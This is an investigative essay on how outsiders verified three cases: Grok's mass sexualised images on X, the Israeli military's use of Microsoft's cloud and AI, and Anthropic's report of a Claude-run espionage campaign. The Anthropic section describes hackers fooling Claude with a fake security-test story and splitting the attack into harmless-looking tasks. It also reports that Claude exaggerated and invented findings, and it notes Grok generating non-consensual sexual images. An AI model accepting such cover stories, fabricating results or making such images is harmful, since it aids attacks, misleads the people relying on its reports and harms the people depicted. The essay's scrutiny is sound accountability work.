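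## Counting the sexualised images made by Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok has a public account on X, so anyone could reply to a photo with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture underneath. The instruction, the picture and the time were all public, so outsiders could collect thousands of examples, compared with the six videos Bellingcat worked from in Douma. There was also no doubt about which AI system had made the pictures.

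The surge in images posted by Grok began on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025, seven months before the surge, about Grok publicly removing women's clothes in images on X.

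### Who counted, and how

The research group AI Forensics published its count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. It covers 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering by subject. Google's model Gemini classified whether each image showed a person, and the person's apparent age, gender and state of dress. It found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the check could reveal large errors in Gemini's results but not smaller ones. Bouchaud didn't claim that the collection was representative and didn't extrapolate from it.

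Other early figures were rougher. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the part of the stream it watched. It also reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. That is hard to believe, because Grok posted about 20,000 images an hour on average during the surge, and 6,700 a day would be little more than 1% of them. The hourly rate in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* fits the later estimates much better, so Indicator may have written "day" for "hour".

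Two larger estimates came out on 22 January. Conger and colleagues took their total number of Grok images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether those were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

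The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to classify them. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. About 65% of the sample met this definition, and 101 images appeared to show children.

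### From 20,000 images to three million

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures. The classifier labelled 12,995 of the 20,000 images, or 64.975%, as sexualised. Multiplying this proportion by the total of about 4.62 million images gives CCDH's estimate of 3,002,712.

For a random sample of n images, the usual 95% margin of error on a proportion p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.64975 × 0.35025/20,000), or about 0.0066. Across 4.62 million images, that is about 31,000 images, so the estimate is 3.00 million, give or take 1%.

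The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives an estimate of 23,338. The same formula gives a margin of error of about 4,500, or 19%, and a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900.

These margins cover only sampling error, which is how far the sample's result may be from what the same classifier would have found in all 4.62 million images. They don't cover the classifier's own mistakes. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), on an AI news site, gives the classifier's F1 score as 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that were flagged. If both were 95%, the errors would roughly cancel out in the total. But the classifier would have the same score if it caught every sexualised image and 9.5% of the images it flagged were not sexualised.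 The total would then be almost 300,000 too high, which is more than nine times the margin of error.

Definitions matter even more. The New York Times and CCDH estimates differ by 1.2 million, which is too much for sampling error to explain. The newspaper counted only women and set out to be conservative, while CCDH counted everyone and included swimwear. CCDH also didn't look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its three million therefore includes bikini pictures that people requested of themselves, as Musk apparently did. There may not have been many of these, since Bouchaud found that 97.5% of requests to Grok in replies came from someone other than the original post's author, though that figure covers every kind of request and not only requests for images.

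Nobody could count victims this way either, since one photo can produce dozens of altered images. But a random sample can include victims whom a collection of news cases may miss. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of similar images on the forum 4chan, argues that earlier research overlooked victims who aren't famous, because they are scattered, their images circulate less, and they get little public attention. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's collection showed public figures.

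### Images that appeared to show minors

Gemini classified 2% of the images in Bouchaud's collection, about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and children who were fully dressed. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the collection, against 0.5% for CCDH. The two groups covered different days and used different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that either was wrong, but it does show how uncertain the figure of 23,338 is. If a classifier wrongly flagged one image in a thousand, those errors would account for 20 of CCDH's 101. Apparent age is also a poor guide to real age, particularly after an AI system has redrawn the body.

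Publications that repeated these figures dropped some of their qualifications. AI Forensics' own policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), changed "18 years old or younger" to "under 18". It also described all 50,000 posts in a second collection as requests for images, although Bouchaud had found only that at least a quarter were. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is CCDH's central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH did not use a legal definition of a sexualised image. These discrepancies do not cast doubt on whether the abuse occurred. Bouchaud documented a case in which a teenager asked Grok for a ballerina picture and strangers then asked for sexual versions, which Grok supplied.

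### What X and the regulators did

| Date | Event | Days since the surge began |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares the bikini picture | 0 |
| 5 January 2026 | AI Forensics publishes its count; Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacts X | 5 |
| 8 January | X limits image requests to Grok's public account to paying users | 8 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation | 12 |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer show real people in revealing clothing | 14 |
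| 22 January | The New York Times and CCDH publish their estimates | 22 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 26 |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation | 287 |

X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's early January statement that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Later that month, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X and xAI didn't answer the New York Times' questions. Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Bouchaud linked to a post from Grok's account as a "public acknowledgement" of the abuse, but a chatbot's reply is poor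 evidence of what its maker knows.

Because the images were public, researchers could check whether X's changes worked. When AI Forensics repeated its measurement, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Images already posted came down more slowly. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. People could still open some removed images through a direct link, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

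The counts were enough to start official inquiries, but Ofcom needs evidence held by X to decide whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within about two weeks of the first contact (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom then planned its own tests of Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

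Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open in October, with no finding on the illegal images. Ofcom can issue a provisional finding only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, and X may then respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October, Ofcom had dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the subject hadn't consented, but it doesn't identify the testers or give a test date.

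The European Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. The case was still undecided on 3 December, 337 days after the surge began. The Commission had told X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). It may soon have to extend that order. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first days of December.

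Some governments acted faster because they didn't wait for a finding. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review the system, and France widened an existing investigation. Common Sense Media (2026) cites an investigation that California's attorney general announced on 14 January.

### Private images and legal risks

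All these counts leave out images people made in private. X's restrictions in January applied to Grok's public account, while the separate Grok app and website went on producing sexual images. AI Forensics found far more explicit images there, including full nudity and sexual acts, but couldn't draw a random sample of them. The fall to below 10% may therefore be partly due to people moving to the app and website, where researchers couldn't count the images. Ofcom said it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, because British law doesn't generally cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. The law does require age checks if the images are pornographic.

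Collecting the public images also carried legal risks. Ofcom points out that possessing an intimate image of a child is illegal in Britain even if the image is artificial. Anyone who downloads an unfiltered sample of Grok's output will probably end up with some such images and can't identify them without looking. Bouchaud documented the worst examples but declined to share them. That is understandable, but it means outsiders can't recheck how AI Forensics classified them, whereas Bellingcat's readers in 2018 could watch the videos themselves.

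Researchers also risk a lawsuit from the platform. In 2023 Musk sued CCDH over how it had collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. A group with less money might reasonably decide not to count the images.

### Access to data under EU law

The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, is meant to make researchers less dependent on companies' goodwill. It entitles eligible researchers to the public data of very large platforms such as X. Since 29 October 2025, qualified researchers have also been able to request internal data, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). They must use this data to study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts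 delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). National regulators vet the applicants.

The law seems to have helped very little with the Grok counts. AI Forensics describes its material only as publicly available, and the New York Times relied on a commercial data company. In early December 2025, weeks before the surge, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform. The right to internal data was too new to be of use. On 19 May 2026, more than four months after the surge, regulators and platforms were still meeting to get the first requests started, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds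 roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised free access to public data, faster screening of applicants, and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape (collect posts automatically). The EU's board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X would audit it. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes, which would have helped researchers count Grok's images a year earlier.

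Internal data could show how many people appeared in the images, how many had complained, and how many requests Grok refused, none of which a public sample can show. It is uncertain whether the data could also cover the app and website, because the law's access rights apply to very large platforms and X has left Grok out of its risk reports. Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, researchers would have a much stronger case for requesting data on the private images.

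## The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services

Unlike the pictures Grok posted publicly, the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza is secret. Most of what the public knows about it comes from intelligence officers and company employees who talked to reporters or leaked documents. They described Lavender, an AI system that picked out people as possible targets, and a vast store of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Nobody outside the military has been able to check the claims about Lavender against the military's records. Microsoft checked some of the claims about the phone calls against its own records. Its first review found nothing, but a second supported part of the sources' account.

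### Six officers and a denial

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, depending on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Fortune noted that the sources were anonymous and that it couldn't verify what they said.

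The most damaging claim came from one source, who said that the people checking the list often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. They did this despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Outsiders can't calculate the number of wrongful deaths from this figure, because they don't know how many people on the list the military attacked.

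The IDF, Israel's armed forces, replied that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people approved for attack. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that its rules required analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) includes an extra opening line calling some of the claims "baseless in fact".

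Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers', as the international law blog Opinio Juris observed in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The IDF described what its rules require, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of a war. But they contradict each other on whether the software scored people. An intelligence officer later told the Associated Press that it did, on a scale of 0 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). That is some corroboration, but this officer was also anonymous and could have been one of the original six.

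Physical evidence from a strike can't show whether software or a person put the victim on the list. The military's approval logs might show how long analysts spent on each name, but the IDF hasn't released any. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That is a good reason to distrust the tools, but it doesn't show how often analysts overruled them.

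### The leaks about Microsoft

The evidence about Microsoft was better from the start because it included the company's internal documents. In January 2025, the Guardian article *Revealed* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft had made deals worth at least $10 million to give the Israeli military technical support after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

The Associated Press published its own investigation in February, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), which drew on usage data from inside Microsoft. In March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the attack. By July 2024 it had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military, which had bought access to its models through Azure,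 Microsoft's cloud service.

Usage data can show that a customer translated a lot of text, but not what the text was or why the customer wanted it translated. For that, the reporters relied on an intelligence officer, who said that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The IDF said that its AI tools produced targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped it minimise civilian casualties. Microsoft declined to comment.

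Microsoft responded on 15 May, according to Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025). After interviewing dozens of employees, reading documents and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no sign that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own machines or on other companies' clouds. It didn't say whether anyone had looked at what the ministry kept on Microsoft's own cloud.

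On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure. Engineers from both sides were working on it by early 2022, about three and a half years before the public learned of the project.

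Some of the reported figures are easy to misread. According to the documents, the military had 11,500 terabytes on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, which the reporters compared to 200 million hours of audio. That works out to about 128 kilobits per second, twice the rate of a standard digital phone line, so the comparison illustrates how much data was stored and isn't a count of recorded hours. The reporters acknowledged that they couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought services from Microsoft. The phrase "a million calls an hour", which became a headline, described the project's goal.

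Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had never known about the surveillance. The IDF said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it acted within international law to fight terrorism. After publication, it also denied ever having worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

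### What the business records could establish

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry. Its findings contradicted the IDF's denial, even though agreeing with the IDF would have been easier for the company.

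Some providers examine what customers do with their models, as Anthropic did when it uncovered an espionage campaign. Microsoft said its privacy commitments ruled out reading customer content in this type of investigation, so its reviewers did not open the ministry's files. They relied on the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages instead. Cloud companies bill by usage, so they have to record which services each account uses and how much. Their emails can also show what staff discussed with the customer. Without opening the files, however, Microsoft couldn't establish that they contained phone calls, or that anyone had used them to choose a target.

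| Claim | Leaked documents | Insiders | Microsoft's second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Israeli military stored data in the Netherlands | Yes, 11,500 terabytes | Yes | Confirmed |
| Unit 8200 was storing data on Azure | Close work with the unit, but not its share of the data | Yes | Disabled services for a unit it didn't name |
| The data included millions of Palestinians' calls | Project's purpose apparently not spelled out | Yes | Files not examined |
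| Officers used the calls to plan air strikes | No documents cited | Yes, three Israeli sources | Files not examined |

Only the insiders supported the most serious claim, which was about air strikes. Microsoft's public wording reflected this, but the company seems to have said more in private. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure. A company can reasonably suspend a service on weaker evidence than it would need to accuse a customer in public, but Microsoft didn't state what standard of proof it used for either.

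### Why the first review missed it

Microsoft hasn't explained why it found nothing in May. It may have been looking mainly for evidence that its products had harmed people, and storing phone calls doesn't look like an attack. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft also cleared the ministry of breaking its terms of service, which by its own account prohibited mass surveillance.

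A better explanation is that reviewers knew where to look the second time. Microsoft said the August allegations were "additional and precise". The Associated Press had already mentioned mass surveillance in February, but the August report named a unit, a country and a type of file. Without knowing what a defence ministry was storing, reviewers would have little reason to question a large storage bill.

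The first review also depended on what employees were willing or able to say. An intelligence source told +972 that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard enough to guess what the unit was doing, because the unit had told them it had run out of space for audio files. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that headquarters had investigated whether the subsidiary's managers were fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft has since said it will review how it oversees security clearances in some countries. It didn't say why, but employees with clearances may be legally unable to tell their employer what a government customer is doing, and interviewing them would then have been of little use.

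Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments. That is fair for the content of the calls. But the leaked documents were Microsoft's own, and the unit had been using Azure for years, so the company probably already had much of the September evidence when it announced in May that it had found none. It also had a financial reason not to search hard, since in 2023 it had estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft was able to confirm a specific allegation from its records within weeks, but it apparently needed outsiders to make the allegation first.

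### After the shut-off

Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) called the decision "an important first step". The decision affected only some services, and Microsoft kept working with the ministry. The surveillance probably continued. According to The Decoder, the data seems to have left the Netherlands after the August report, and the Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

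The move also made the data harder for European investigators to reach. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data if a court suspected it had been used to violate human rights. A Dutch court might have obtained the data that Microsoft refused to look at. Publishing the story gave the unit a reason to move the evidence before anyone with legal powers had copied it.

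The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left at the end of May 2026. Microsoft gave no reason, according to Halverson's *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe*. Globes linked his departure to the investigation and reported that several managers responsible for governance had left too. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June, left the factual findings unchanged and didn't mention the departures. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. It also said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules, but didn't say what the ministry replied. Globes expected Microsoft and the ministry to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

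### How far to trust the insiders

Six sources are weaker evidence if they all heard the same story in the same office. Readers can't tell whether that happened with Lavender, because the officers' anonymity hides how each of them knew what they described. The phone call story is stronger because its sources worked for two different organisations and documents supported part of what they said. Microsoft partly confirmed that story, which is a reason to take +972's other reporting more seriously, although it isn't evidence about Lavender itself.

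The sources may have had motives to exaggerate. Some were clearly uneasy about the surveillance, and a person who leaks secrets out of conscience may describe the worst cases as typical. But several others defended the phone call project, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. When supporters and opponents of a secret programme describe it in much the same way, it very likely exists. The sources are less reliable on matters of degree, such as how often an analyst spent only 20 seconds on a target.

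No court or inquiry has tested any of this testimony. A judge could question the officers in private and order the military to produce its logs. UN panels also use confidential sources, but they can keep the details in a secure archive. Here the public has to trust the reporters. Naming the sources would make them easier to assess, but it would expose them to prosecution and discourage others from coming forward.

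Company employees face smaller risks, but they can still lose their jobs. Halverson reports that since 2024 Microsoft has fired many employees who protested against its work with Israel, including two who disrupted its anniversary celebration. Microsoft punished them for protesting, not for leaking, but the firings may still have made their colleagues more cautious. The company has since opened an anonymous channel, Trusted Technology Review, for concerns about how it develops or deploys technology. Its ban on retaliation covers these reports, but they go to Microsoft itself, which found nothing in May 2025.

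The whistleblower laws in force in 2026 would help few of the people in this case. A 2019 European Union directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, including data protection law, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It might protect a Microsoft employee in the Netherlands who reported unlawful handling of personal data. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information. People who go to the press get protection under the directive only in certain conditions, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

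California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. The act wasn't written for a cloud engineer who notices an intelligence agency's audio files, and it doesn't cover leaks to newspapers. Neither law would protect an Israeli intelligence officer from prosecution in Israel for revealing military secrets.

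## The AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic found that some of its customers were using its AI model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It found this by examining what they asked Claude to do, whereas Microsoft's reviewers didn't open the Israeli military's files. Almost everything the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025.

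Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. It informed the authorities and industry partners and notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but did not say how many of the 30 it had told.

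The public therefore heard about the campaign roughly two months after Anthropic detected it. The delay from the start of the campaign was longer, but outsiders can't tell how much longer because Anthropic didn't say when the hackers started.

### What the provider could see

The hackers chose the targets and built software that gave Claude one small task at a time. They told Claude that the work was a legitimate security test. Each task looked harmless by itself, so the only way to recognise the attack was to look at many tasks together.

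The victims would have struggled to do this because the hackers relied mostly on common, freely available tools. A company that found these tools on its network would have had little reason to suspect that an AI system was running them, or that dozens of other organisations were under attack. Anthropic could link the sessions through the hackers' accounts. It also had their instructions, including their cover story, and knew what hours they worked. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the group mostly kept office hours, didn't work weekends and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

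A provider's logs can reveal a lot about its users. In a later case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as computing undergraduates and knew that one was interviewing for a job at a security firm. An investigator could hardly have learned that from the victims' servers. Customers might not want an outside body to have such logs because they can contain this kind of detail.

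But the logs can be misleading. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so Anthropic couldn't rely on its claims that a break-in had succeeded. Anthropic said it had "validated" a handful of intrusions but didn't say how. Account data can also identify the wrong person. In 2026, Anthropic found that a lone activist had attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paying customer's account, so the attacks appeared under the names of the keys' owners.

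### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20% of the work, but it didn't explain how it had worked out that share. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People's share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, so the estimate must include something besides time. Time is a poor measure anyway, because a person can make the most important decision, whether to approve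 an attack, in two minutes.

The estimate also seems to leave out the software that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built that software and that building it was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but said it still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic hadn't called it fully automatic. The announcement's phrase "without substantial human intervention" suggests less human involvement than Klein described.

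Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Outsiders might have found the first figure implausible, but they had no data to work out the right one. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, but an ordinary script can easily match it, so the speed shows only that the attack was automated. The evidence that an AI system was making choices during the attack is in the conversation logs, which Anthropic hasn't released.

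### What the critics couldn't check

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this, such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that outsiders could do nothing with the report and that existing defences already caught the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called it "made up". That is hard to believe, because Anthropic said it had informed the authorities and some of the targets, any of whom could have exposed a fabrication.

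Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. This may well have protected the most likely victims, and if Anthropic had published the addresses, the hackers would have known which addresses to abandon. But an organisation outside those agreements couldn't find out whether it was one of the 30, and the public still had to trust Anthropic.

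Indicators would also have confirmed only part of Anthropic's account. A bank might have found the hackers' address in its records and learned that they had attacked it, but not that Claude had done most of the work. To judge that, outsiders would need the prompts, code samples and examples of the AI's failures that Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for. Anthropic could have released some of these with the victims' details removed.

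The attribution to China is even harder to check. Anthropic had "high confidence" in it, but the report gave neither its method nor its evidence, as SC Media pointed out. Klein later mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. He said there was more he couldn't disclose. The overlaps could be strong evidence, but he didn't describe them. The office hours are weak evidence, since many people in China keep them without working for the state.

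Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job. The students in the 2026 case also used it, though they had every reason to avoid attention.

Anthropic had an interest in how readers took the story. Reporting that a hostile state had used Claude advertised both the model's abilities and the company's skill at catching abuse, and Anthropic used the same report to advise security teams to use more AI. But it was also admitting that hackers had tricked its product into attacking governments. Anthropic's interests are more reason to doubt the report's emphasis than its basic facts. The report includes no response from the Chinese government and no mention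 of Anthropic asking for one.

### Whether anyone has confirmed it

Official bodies have repeated Anthropic's account without adding much to it. In November 2025, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company to testify, but its letter took the facts of the campaign from Anthropic's report. The committee held a hearing on 17 December. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* is an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. It closely follows Anthropic's description, but says only that the group had a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than calling it state-sponsored.

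No government or other company appears to have published independent evidence of the campaign in the year since. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Their advisory supports a separate accusation that Anthropic has made against Chinese companies, but doesn't help establish who GTG-1002 was.

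### Misuse reports in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the criticism. It is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, and covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. For several cases, it now lists indicators of compromise, including internet addresses that outsiders can look up. It also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

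One case also has some outside support. Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking hacker had used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, partly by tampering with hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had described the same method of theft two months earlier, though it isn't clear whether the two companies reached their findings independently. The 2025 campaign has no similar outside account.

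The report's timing is a weaker point. Anthropic had published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, then waited ten months to publish the next. The new report covers activity that the company stopped from December 2025 onwards, so some cases may have been nine months old when the public first read about them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish findings about misuse and, like Anthropic, each decides what to disclose and when.

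The problem is hard to measure from Anthropic's reports, which name few victims and describe cases that Anthropic says "aren't typical". Anthropic has separately analysed 832 accounts that it identified through automated checks and its own investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure doesn't show how many malicious users it missed, or how many honest security testers it banned by mistake, which is a real possibility when hackers pose as security testers. The reports are also about customers, so they don't show how a provider would treat harm by its own agents, such as OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal.

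### Attackers who leave no provider logs

If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer, a provider has no conversations to read and no account to ban. As large providers get better at catching hackers, hackers have more reason to switch to open-weight models, so the number of cases in misuse reports could fall while attacks increase.

Nobody knows how many have switched already. Cisco's Talos team studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online and found that the hackers mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But the histories came from tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which people tend to use with closed models. The collection wouldn't include hackers who ran local models and kept their histories private.

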